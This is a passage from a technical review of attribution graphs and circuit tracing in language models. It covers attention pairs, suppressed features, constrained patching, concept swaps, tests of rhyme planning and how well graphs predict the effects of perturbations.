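There is a natural way to extend the graphs. Before normalization across positions, the attention score between positions $q$ and $k$ is, up to a constant factor, $x_q^T W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If a dictionary breaks each residual stream into features, with activations $a_i$ and directions $d_i$ at position $q$ and activations $b_j$ and directions $d_j$ at position $k$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

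$$s_{qk} \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j\right)$$

In the "Aunt Sally" example, one large term should pair a feature for "Aunt" at the current position with a feature for "the previous word was Aunt" at the position of "Sally", and this pairing is the missing part of the explanation.

Hanna and colleagues point to 2025 work by Harish Kamath and co-authors that uses additional SAEs to extend attribution graphs to attention. How far such methods repair the omission depends partly on pruning, which must be heavy because 100 active features at each position give 10,000 pairs for every head and every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues add that several heads may share the work, so that no single head's pairs make sense alone.

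The sum also accounts for only one score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with the scores at all other positions. To explain why the model chose option B, a researcher also has to explain why the scores for A and C were lower. The features are again only approximate, so if errors account for 10 per cent of the contribution on each side of the product, the terms that involve only features cover about 81 per cent of the score.

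The omission remained in the common open tools. At the time of the replication report, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on open models. Hanna and colleagues listed attribution from attention patterns as a feature still to be added to circuit-tracer. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still froze attention and called tracing it an important next step. They plan to use a method from a separate paper on sparse attention, which trains a model further so that it has fewer attention connections. Fewer connections should be easier to explain, but the explanation would describe the retrained model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

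### Features that were switched off

A graph shows only active features, but a feature can also matter because something switched it off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are suppressed when the question is about a familiar person, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature receives +5 from the general form of the question. On the prompt about Michael Jordan, it also receives −8 from features for a known person. Its preactivation is −3, so its activation is zero and it gets no node. The −8 edge has no target, so it is missing from the graph too, even though without it the model would have declined to answer. There is no error node either, since the feature was correctly inactive and the dictionary reconstructed all of the MLP output.

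The graph can show suppression only if the suppressed feature stays active. If the known-person features had contributed only −4, for example, the "can't answer" feature would have stayed on with a value of 1, and the graph could have shown the negative edge.

Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they already suspect which ones matter. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the features active on prompts about known and unknown people. Sparse feature circuits built from paired prompts have an advantage because a feature that is off for the Jordan prompt and on for the Batkin prompt gets a score like any other.

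The drawback is that someone has to think of the right comparison, whereas attribution graphs are appealing because they need only one prompt and no hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search, which would ablate each active feature in turn and record which inactive features switch on. This would find the "can't answer" feature if a single known-person feature were suppressing it, but not if several were each enough to suppress it.

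## Perturbing features to test a particular circuit

The scores in the last section come from the graph alone, so they cannot show whether the original model takes the steps in the graph. To test this, researchers change features in the original model and measure the effects. Suppose that in the graph, feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of token X. If the model works this way, suppressing A should lower the activations of B and C and the probability of X.

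Perturbing features in the replacement model would not show whether the original model uses the same circuit. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes images as well as text. With a picture of Mars as input, they suppressed features for Mars and activated features for Earth, and both the later features and the answer changed to Earth-related ones. However, they ran all their interventions on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and they judged the results by inspection. The change is evidence that they understood the replacement model's circuit, but the experiment did not test Gemma's own MLPs.

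### Constrained patching

A per-layer transcoder feature writes at one layer, so researchers can change it by adding or subtracting a multiple of its decoder vector there. Changing a CLT feature at a single layer would test only part of an edge, because the feature writes to several layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change it over a range of layers, using a method they call constrained patching:

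1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a range of layers and a factor $M$ by which to multiply the activation of feature $s$.
3. At each layer $\ell$ in the range, add the resulting change to the recorded MLP output $y^\ell$:

$$\tilde y^{\,\ell} = y^\ell + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$$

4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these new values and the attention patterns fixed at the recorded ones. After the range, the MLPs respond as usual.
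5. Compare the later features and the output with those of the first run.

With $M = 0$, this removes what the feature wrote. With $M = -1$, it subtracts the same amount again.

Running the model as usual and adding the change at every layer can count the feature's effect more than once. Suppose a feature writes one unit at each of layers 2, 3 and 4, and that in the original model layers 3 and 4 write their units by copying what the previous layer wrote. Removing the feature should lower the total by 3. If a researcher subtracts one unit at layer 2, layer 3 has nothing to copy, so its output already falls by 1. Subtracting the feature's decoder vector at layer 3 as well makes that fall 2. Layer 4 copies the fall of 2, and subtracting another unit there makes it 3. The total has fallen by 6, twice the right amount. Constrained patching avoids this by computing all the outputs in the range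 beforehand from the recorded ones, so the change at one layer does not affect the MLP outputs at later layers in the range.

The drawback is that fixing the MLP outputs also blocks real effects of the perturbation. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature's activation at layer 3 can change, but that change can't have any further effect through the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, because those are already fixed.

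Ameisen and colleagues describe an alternative, iterative patching, which recomputes feature values inside the range. This captures the knock-on effects, but only as the transcoder computes them. If the transcoder contained a step from B to C that the model lacked, iterative patching would reproduce that step inside the range. Errors also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking the edges of a graph.

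### Which results could have come out differently

Many apparent confirmations are certain in advance. If the range ends at the layer where B reads, suppressing A changes B's preactivation by

$$\Delta h_B = (M-1)\,A_{A\to B}$$

where $A_{A\to B}$ is the edge weight in the graph. Take the feature from the earlier example, with a preactivation of 5.0 and an edge of 3.0 from one of its sources. Setting $M = -1$ for that source lowers the preactivation by 6.0, to −1.0, and the feature switches off. This looks like a successful prediction, but it only repeats the calculation that produced the edge, with the same decoder vectors, attention patterns and encoder vector. It would succeed even with a dictionary of random directions.

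Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that the effect on B comes "for free" and that the real test is what happens to C and X. Those effects have to pass through the model's own MLPs after the end of the range, where the graph can fail in two ways. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or the chain of steps may not exist in the model.

Even if C falls when A is suppressed, the effect may not pass through B, because A may also have a direct edge to C. Suppressing B separately tests only the edge from B to C, so it doesn't resolve this. A better test is to suppress A while holding B at its original value. If C then barely changes, A's effect on C was mostly through B.

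Graphs also imply that some effects should be small. Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the graph showed two parallel paths to "basketball", one from the name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either path's features strongly affected the basketball logit but affected the other path's features much less. If the two paths had been steps in a single chain, suppressing the first would also have suppressed the second.

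### Addition and an acronym

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway that computes the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. On the last-digit pathway, features for a number ending in 6 ("_6") and a number ending in 9 ("_9") feed a "_6 + _9" feature, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the other pathways, features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92, which combines with the last digit to give 95.

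Ameisen and colleagues set the features in each group to the negative of their original values. Suppressing either "_6" or "_9" suppressed the whole last-digit pathway and left the features for the size of the sum mostly intact. Suppressing the size features did the reverse. This is good evidence that the pathways are largely separate, at least on this prompt.

With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, and with "_9" suppressed, it answered 91. Both answers support the graph's claim that the last digit should go wrong while the sum stays roughly right. The specific digits are harder to explain. The model could have reached 98 by adding the remaining 9 to itself to get 18 and keeping the 8, but by the same reasoning, the second answer should have been 92, from 6 + 6 = 12. This doubling explanation was not part of the graph and was added only after seeing the 98. Ameisen and colleagues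 report both results and warn against reading too much into such numbers.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test of the same features. The "_6 + _9" feature was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count up from 1959, so the year of this one is 36 + 1959 = 1995. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is the one expected from adding 9 and 9, even though the text contains no sum. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, and most of its influence came through later features for the sum, so constrained patching did not guarantee this result.

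The tests of the acronym "DAG" gave similar but less striking results. Suppressing the features for each word lowered the activations of the features for saying its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered those of the "say DA_" features. The results also depended heavily on the strength of the intervention. Setting the "say _A" group to −1 times its value barely affected the output, and an effect appeared only at −5 times. Ameisen and colleagues note that this group contains a single feature, compared with six for "say D_", and that it affects the output only through "say DA_".

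### Strength, groups and layers

Setting a feature to −1 or −5 times its original value removes its contribution and also pushes the model's activations in the opposite direction, possibly into a state that no text would produce. Ameisen and colleagues do this because setting features to zero often has little effect on the output. They suspect that their experiments capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the roles shown in the graph. One likely reason is that constrained patching stops at some layer and leaves what the feature writes to later layers unchanged. Another is that other features or the reconstruction error carry some of the same information.

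A strong enough perturbation in almost any direction will disturb a model. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured this on factual questions in four domains. They compared features labelled with the relevant concepts against random features, matched for number and layer. In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. A fall in the probability of the right answer is therefore weak evidence that a group of features does what its label says. Selective effects, such as getting the last digit of a sum wrong but its approximate size right, are harder to produce by general disturbance.

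Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features in groups, the "supernodes" of their diagrams. A graph often has many features with similar roles, each of which contributes only part of a step, so changing one alone may do very little. However, a group can pass the test even when only some of its members matter. Researchers could also adjust a group until it gave the result they wanted, but Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

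The choice of layers is more worrying because, for each group, Ameisen and colleagues tried different end points for the range and reported the one that suppressed the output most. Letting the end point vary makes some sense, since a range that ends too early leaves out much of what the features write, and one that ends too late fixes the outputs of the features that should pass the effect on. In the acronym case, the features that turn "Analytics" into "DAG" are at layer 13 and beyond, so the effect on the output should level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range extends further. But picking the largest effect biases the result upwards. If suppression had no consistent effect and the measurements merely varied from layer to layer, the largest of 15 would still look like an effect. Researchers could instead choose the end point before running the experiment, using the graph, which shows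 where the next features in the chain read.

They also freeze attention patterns, which makes the experiment match the graph but leaves out any effect that depends on where the model attends.

Ameisen and colleagues call this validation "very coarse". The edges imply how large an effect any feature has on any other at any layer, but these experiments mostly check whether a whole group of features has an effect in the right direction at the most favourable layer.

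### Swapping one concept for another

Replacing a concept is more informative than suppressing it, because the graph then implies a specific new answer, which general disruption to the model is unlikely to produce. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of "the state containing Dallas", and it correctly answered "Austin". Their graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that skips "Texas".

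Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the "Texas" features but not the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers ran a second prompt about Oakland to find features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places also worked, although those that were not US states needed a larger perturbation.

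These swaps are good evidence that the model can get from a state to its capital on this prompt, the only one they use. They don't show how much the model normally relies on that route rather than the shortcut, because the injected features may be stronger than any the model would produce by itself.

Birardi and Paulo ran such swaps on a much larger scale, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. For each pair of items, such as two states, they suppressed the features for one and amplified the features for the other. They counted an intervention as a success if the continuation contained the first token of the other item's answer. They let attention change in response to the interventions.

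| Question | Pairs | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features again match the labelled ones in number and layer. Another control changed the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled ones, and succeeded on only 4.2 per cent of the state pairs. Success therefore depends on the features' labels as well as their influence.

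The success rates still count the best of many attempts, so a researcher should expect lower rates from a single attempt with settings chosen in advance. For every pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of three groups of features, which for the state question stand for the city, the state and the capital. If the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls, so the comparison is fair.

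Some of the combinations also provide little evidence about two-step recall. Amplifying features that mean "say Austin" should make the model output "Austin" whether or not it represents Texas. The 72.8 per cent includes any such successes, so it is not a success rate for the intermediate step. Measuring that rate would require swaps restricted to the state features.

The low rate for paintings is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Birardi and Paulo say their labels, the graphs or the CLT could be at fault. A failed swap doesn't necessarily refute a circuit unless researchers agreed beforehand which features and what strength should be enough for the swap to work.

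### Switching languages

The same problem arises when researchers try to change the language a model answers in. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The graphs suggested that the model represents the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to and the output language separately. If so, researchers should be able to change each one without changing the others.

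The researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. Replacing features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt, gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer. The Chinese results are impressive because the researchers chose the features using English prompts, so that choice could not have built in the Chinese answer. The synonym swap began to work only at about four times the features' normal activation, which is unnaturally strong, and the researchers used six times.

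*Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper come from the same group, but *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports a similar experiment by other researchers, on small models trained on five languages. Its graphs suggest that a few very frequently active features in the late layers select the output language. The researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's, using activations from a translated prompt. The correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

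A rise in the ranking supports the claim that these features influence the language, but it doesn't mean the output has switched language. The model still won't output a word that has risen from 500th to 5th place. Getting the right word into first place usually required changing further features or trying a range of strengths. This suggests that the late features are only part of the mechanism. It also makes the successful cases weaker tests, because a failure at one strength led to another attempt and did not count against the circuit.

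### Planning ahead

Lindsey and colleagues also used perturbations to test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph for the last word, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

To test whether position mattered, the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green" at each token in turn. This affected the last word only at the line break. They also traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the wording in the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".

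They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Some of the new lines lead up to the word well, such as "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". In others it is tacked on, as in "who tried to be helpful and green". This result shows that activating these features can control the ending, but not how often the model plans. Only about half of the poems the researchers examined had features for a planned word, either because the model does not always plan or because the CLT missed the features.

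*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* takes more care over what would count as planning. Its definition has two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** A representation inside the model causes it to produce a particular word or concept later on, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word.

The second condition excludes cases that only look like planning. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" and later say it. But "is" would come next whatever the capital, so the representation of "Austin" has probably not shaped the words leading up to "Austin".

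A simple test case is the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the noun will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten most strongly activating texts. They then set these features to zero where a Qwen-3 model had chosen correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly.

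Removing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and requires no planning. Boosting random features did not help, but removing random features sometimes did harm.

Hanna and Ameisen also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features might promote "an" directly because their decoder vectors point towards that token. They repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, which left only direct effects. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the features now did harm as often as it helped. Much of the influence must therefore pass through other features, as it does in the graph, where "accountant" feeds features for saying "a" or "an". The chain from A to C needs this kind of control, because it separates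 direct effects from those that pass through other features.

The results for rhyming couplets met the condition for forward planning but not the other condition. Using 985 opening lines, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted features for a different one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60 per cent.

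To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the line written under steering and the model's original line, then had the steered model complete each one. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both, so there was no sign of strong backward planning.

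The steering had also changed the words in the middle of the line. Without the second test, those changes could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was writing towards the new rhyme. The evidence of backward planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku consists of similar changes, the graph for "like", and sample lines of mixed quality. Claude may well plan more than these Qwen models do, but nobody has run the same test on it.

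The negative result has limits too. The rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, and Hanna and Ameisen chose the steering strengths by hand. The two largest models they steered, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, did slightly better after the steered line. In a few couplets, these models also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", shortly before they wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced the whole phrase, so they may plan a few words ahead even if they do not plan a whole line ahead.

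## Measuring how well graphs predict perturbations

The experiments in the last section tested claims that researchers chose because they were interesting. An attribution graph implies thousands of other claims about how strongly each feature affects the output and every later feature. Ameisen and colleagues tested these in bulk by ablating features one at a time and comparing the measured effects with those the graph implied.

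### Effects on the output

Pruning relies on logit influence, so pruned graphs would leave out the wrong features if influence were a poor guide to a feature's effect on the model's output. To test how well influence predicts this effect, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the ablation. They used constrained patching, which fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, and varied the range. They then correlated the divergence with the feature's activation, its direct edge to the logit, and its logit influence, which also includes paths through other features.

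Influence was the best predictor and activation the worst. Influence differs from the direct edge mainly by including multi-step paths, so its better predictions are evidence that the model has something like those paths.

The correlation is between logarithms, so it reflects whether influence predicts the order of magnitude of an effect. This suits effects that vary widely in size, but it gives the difference between divergences of 0.00001 and 0.0001, neither of which matters, as much weight as the difference between 0.01 and 0.1. KL divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of an effect. If the graph showed a feature supporting "Austin" and ablating it made "Austin" more likely, the feature would still count as having a large effect, as predicted.

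Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, ran a related comparison on Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT. They edited a fact in the model's weights, for example to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph had changed. They then patched features in the unedited model to test whether this suppressed the old answer or promoted the new one. For comparison, they ranked all the features in the graph by influence or activation.

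They tested single features on eight edits and found that these rarely had much effect. Ranking by influence usually found stronger features than their own score did, and ranking by activation was no better than picking at random. Patching whole groups of features, which they tested on 24 edits, had much larger effects. The top 5 per cent of features by their own score raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features ranked by influence. The two rankings were about equally good at suppressing the old answer. These figures are for the strength and layer range that worked best for each group.

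Friedman and Song also tried a score that used only changes in edges, and it did no better than random. This counts against using such changes to find important features, but it is weaker evidence about the edges themselves, because the CLT was trained on the unedited model and fitted the edited one poorly. On the edited prompts, the graph replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3.

### Effects of one feature on another

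The influence matrix also contains a score for every pair of features. Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in turn and measured the absolute change in each later feature's activation as a fraction of its original value. They compared these effects with the influence scores using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how each measure ranks the pairs. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts.

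Scatter plots for three of the examples show few pairs with high influence and no effect, or with low influence and a large effect. The result could have been different if, for instance, features that were off at the start had switched on and compensated for the ablation, which the graph would not have predicted.

The figure combines some pairs that are too easy to predict with others that are unfairly hard. The ablation covered the layer where the source feature reads and the next two layers, a choice Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. The direct effect is nearly guaranteed if the target reads within that range, but if the target is much later, the ablation leaves out whatever the source writes beyond the range.

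Even a crude graph could achieve a correlation of 0.72. If a graph correctly separated the half of the pairs with stronger effects from the half with weaker effects, but ordered the pairs randomly within each half, its Spearman correlation would be 0.75. A simple rule, such as that features mostly affect features in nearby layers, might account for some of the correlation. Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with simpler predictors in the output test, but they give no such baseline for the 0.72.

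A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effects. If the graph overstated every effect tenfold, the order, and therefore the score, would be the same. *FlyHack* (2026) tests attribution methods on models of the fly's visual system. It found that the methods ranked the important connections highly whichever baseline they used, but their estimates of effect size were meaningful only for the kind of intervention they were designed to predict.

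The sign of the effect is also untested, because the influence score uses absolute edge weights and so can't predict whether ablating a feature will raise or lower another. Other work on feature circuits leaves out the sign as well. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) counts a link between SAE features as validated if an ablation changes the target by at least two standard deviations in either direction. This is enough to find strong connections, which was the purpose, but it doesn't distinguish excitatory links from inhibitory ones.

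Ignoring the sign can also make a correct graph look wrong. Suppose feature A excites feature B through one path and inhibits it equally through another. The influence of A on B is large, but ablating A leaves B unchanged. Even a graph with no mistakes would therefore score below 1. Researchers could measure how far below by running the same ablations in the local replacement model, which follows the graph by construction, and checking how well influence predicts their effects.

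*DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. For each graph, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one in the original generator and measured the change in the preactivations of the rest. On 30 graphs, the Spearman correlation between influence and the measured change was 0.66 when they traced the inputs of up to 500 features per graph, and 0.69 with up to 1,500.

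These figures are encouragingly close to 0.72, given how different the models and dictionaries are. The test was also harder in two ways. Attention and the later MLPs could respond to the ablation, so direct effects were not guaranteed. And since all 30 features were influential, there was less to gain from merely separating strong features from negligible ones. But the test also ignored the sign.

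### The same perturbation in two models

Influence is only a summary of a graph, so the tests above can't separate flaws in the summary from flaws in the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly by perturbing the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and comparing the results.

Before the perturbation, the two models match exactly because of the error nodes. The researchers froze the attention patterns in both and perturbed one token position at a time. Features in the replacement model could respond freely, including those that had been off. There were three kinds of perturbation:

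- adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream
- adding a random direction to the residual stream
- changing the activation of an earlier feature.

Ameisen and colleagues consider the last of these the most realistic. Random directions may point where the model's activations hardly vary, and the replacement model is most sensitive to changes along encoder vectors.

At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones. Call the resulting change $\Delta_M$ in the original model and $\Delta_R$ in the replacement. They compared the directions of the two changes by cosine similarity and their values by a normalized squared error, which in its usual form is

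$$\cos = \frac{\Delta_M\cdot\Delta_R}{\|\Delta_M\|\,\|\Delta_R\|} \qquad\qquad E = \frac{\|\Delta_R-\Delta_M\|^2}{\|\Delta_M\|^2}$$

A replacement model that predicted no change at all would have an error of 1.

One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. That similarity is at the favourable end of the range for the largest CLT, which ran from about 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the kind of perturbation. If two vectors have the same length, the error equals $2 - 2\cos$, which is 0.4 for a cosine of 0.8. So one layer on, the replacement model seems to get the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in its direction.

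The significance of this result depends on how much the two models would have agreed anyway. If the comparison uses the residual stream, part of the change is the original perturbation, which the residual connection carries forward unchanged in both models. Suppose the perturbation has length 1 and the next MLP responds with a change of length 0.75 at right angles to it. A replacement model that did not respond would still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an error of 0.36. Comparing against this model would show how much the features contribute.

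The discrepancies compound after the first layer. This also happens in the full replacement model, but there reconstruction errors start it. Here the models matched exactly until the perturbation, so the growing gap comes from their different responses to it.

The predicted direction of the change gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can become very inaccurate. Suppose the replacement model gets the direction exactly right but overstates the growth of the change by 20 per cent at each layer. After ten layers, its predicted change is about six times the true size. The cosine similarity is still 1, but the error is about 27, far worse than predicting no change.

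Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the error in size. In the original model, a perturbation that makes the residual stream longer also increases the number that normalization divides by, which weakens the effect on the next layer. In the local replacement model, that number stays at its original value, so this weakening does not occur. If they are right, much of the error comes from how the graph is built, and better features would not remove it.

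Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at matching the direction of the model's response to perturbations and clearly worse at matching its magnitude. Reconstruction error and graph scores improve with dictionary size, so a researcher who used them to choose a dictionary could end up with one that responds less like the model.

Per-layer transcoders and CLTs had broadly similar cosine similarities. The per-layer transcoders had lower error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest dictionaries their error grew slightly faster over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that CLT error may grow more slowly because shorter paths leave fewer steps for errors to build up. CLTs can skip steps that the model takes, but this test gives little sign that skipping them makes the predictions much worse. An average over many perturbations could still miss a shortcut that matters only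 for certain features.

### Why case studies still succeed

Many experiments on particular circuits have worked, which may seem odd given how poorly the replacement model predicts the effects of a perturbation several layers later. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this tension. They describe their predictions as reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers after it, and suggest that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

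Part of the explanation is that a case study is an easier test of the replacement model. The perturbation passes through the original model, so the replacement's errors do not accumulate from layer to layer. Researchers then check only a few groups of features and the output, whereas the comparison of activations covers every direction, including many unrelated to the answer. A graph could therefore identify the main steps correctly and still score poorly on the full comparison.

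Another possibility is that coarse tests are easy to pass. Most of the case studies check only the direction of a group's effect, at the most favourable layer range. Grouping alone makes the direction much easier to predict. Suppose each feature's true effect is the predicted effect plus a random error that is typically twice as large. A single feature will have the predicted sign about 69 per cent of the time. For a group of six with equal predicted effects and independent errors, the combined effect will have the predicted sign about 89 per cent of the time. Choosing the best layer range further raises the chance of passing.

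Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Easy tests could explain many of the results in which suppressing one group of features merely lowered the activation of the next, but they do not explain the most specific results well, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento". A stricter case study would choose features at random from the graph and predict the size of each effect.

### The signs of the strongest edges

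The largest test by number of interventions does check signs, but only for a small selection of edges. Der and colleagues built graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct from three kinds of SAE at four layers. One kind has features for a whole conversation turn, another has ordinary features for single tokens, and a nested kind combines the two. They took 300 conversations with two, four or six turns and tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

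For each edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's decoder direction at every token of the source's turn and measured the change in the target feature's preactivation. The sign of the change matched the sign of the edge nearly 100 per cent of the time on average, and at least 95 per cent in every graph.

The figure of nearly 100 per cent counts every edge whose effect went in the predicted direction, however far off the predicted size was. The strongest edges are also the least likely to have the wrong sign. Der and colleagues' graph for one 14-turn conversation had 10.4 million edges before pruning, and a test of the top 40 gives little evidence about the rest.

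The match was also close to guaranteed by the way they calculated the edges. For a source turn with $|T|$ tokens, the edge weight is

$$W = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t} a_t\,(d\cdot g_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the source's activation at token $t$, $d$ is its decoder direction and $g_t$ is the gradient of the target's preactivation. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change, so adding $d$ at every token should change the target by about

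$$\sum_t d\cdot g_t$$

In the turn-level SAE, $a_t$ is the same positive number for every token, so the two expressions must have the same sign. A mismatch would mean the gradient was misleading even for a change of length 1, which is probably small compared with the model's activations. The result supports the gradient approximation, but it is not evidence that the features are the right ones, because arbitrary directions should pass this test about as well.

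Der and colleagues also correlated the edge weights with the sizes of the effects. They found substantial agreement for all three kinds of SAE, though it was weakest for turn-level features. Agreement fell as conversations got longer, probably because a gradient leaves out more of what happens in a long text.

These correlations may understate how accurate the gradients are. The edge weight includes the source's activation, but the perturbation has the same length for every source. If two sources have the same gradient but activations of 1 and 10, their edge weights differ tenfold, while the expected effects of perturbing them are identical. Scaling each perturbation to the feature's activation would test the weights more fairly.

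### Small changes to one MLP

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests one MLP at a time, so errors cannot compound. It compares the Jacobian of each MLP with that of its per-layer transcoder. A Jacobian is a matrix that shows how much each output changes in response to a tiny change in each input. If a transcoder computes its output the way the MLP does, their Jacobians should be similar, as well as their outputs.

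For layer 22 of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two matrices was only about 0.3. Features whose encoder and decoder closely match a single MLP neuron did as well on their own as the whole transcoder, while the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Other layers gave similar results.

A low similarity is partly unavoidable, because a transcoder with 100 active features can respond to at most 100 independent directions of change at once, whereas an MLP may respond to thousands. If an MLP responded equally to 2,500 directions and a transcoder reproduced 100 of them perfectly, the similarity would be 0.2. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons, the similarity in late layers was at least as high as the transcoder's.

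This result is negative for most of the features in the dictionary, but it concerns only tiny changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how well the transcoders predict larger interventions, though they did ablate features in one case study, on addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which write to a small part of the space of possible outputs. Ablating the contributions of the transcoder features that match those neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. Other features write to the same part of the space, but none strongly affected the answers.

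## Tests on small models whose mechanism is known

A transcoder that matches its MLP poorly, as with the Jacobian similarity of 0.3 in Gemma 3 4B, may compute its outputs by a different method, or it may use the right method and leave out details that don't need explaining. Researchers have no list of a large model's true steps to check against, but they can set a small model's weights by hand, train a transcoder on that model, and compare the transcoder's features with the steps they put in.

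Knowing a model's mechanism helps most with features that look reasonable. Suppose a transcoder feature fires only on one well-known sentence. Language models do memorize some sentences, so the feature could accurately describe the model. But if researchers built the model and gave it no memory of that sentence, the feature is wrong, no matter how much it lowers the reconstruction error.

Tests on small models can prove that a kind of mistake happens and help explain why, but they can't measure how common it is in large models.

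### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, used a one-layer model that takes the absolute value of each entry of its input. It needs two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The entries never interact, so nothing in the model connects $x_1$ to $y_2$.

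Each entry in the training data had a fixed chance of taking a random value between −1 and 1 and was otherwise zero. A transcoder trained on this data with a tanh sparsity penalty learned the model's own neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear again and again in the transcoder's training data. The model itself stayed the same. When $p$ made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature, which contributes

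$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

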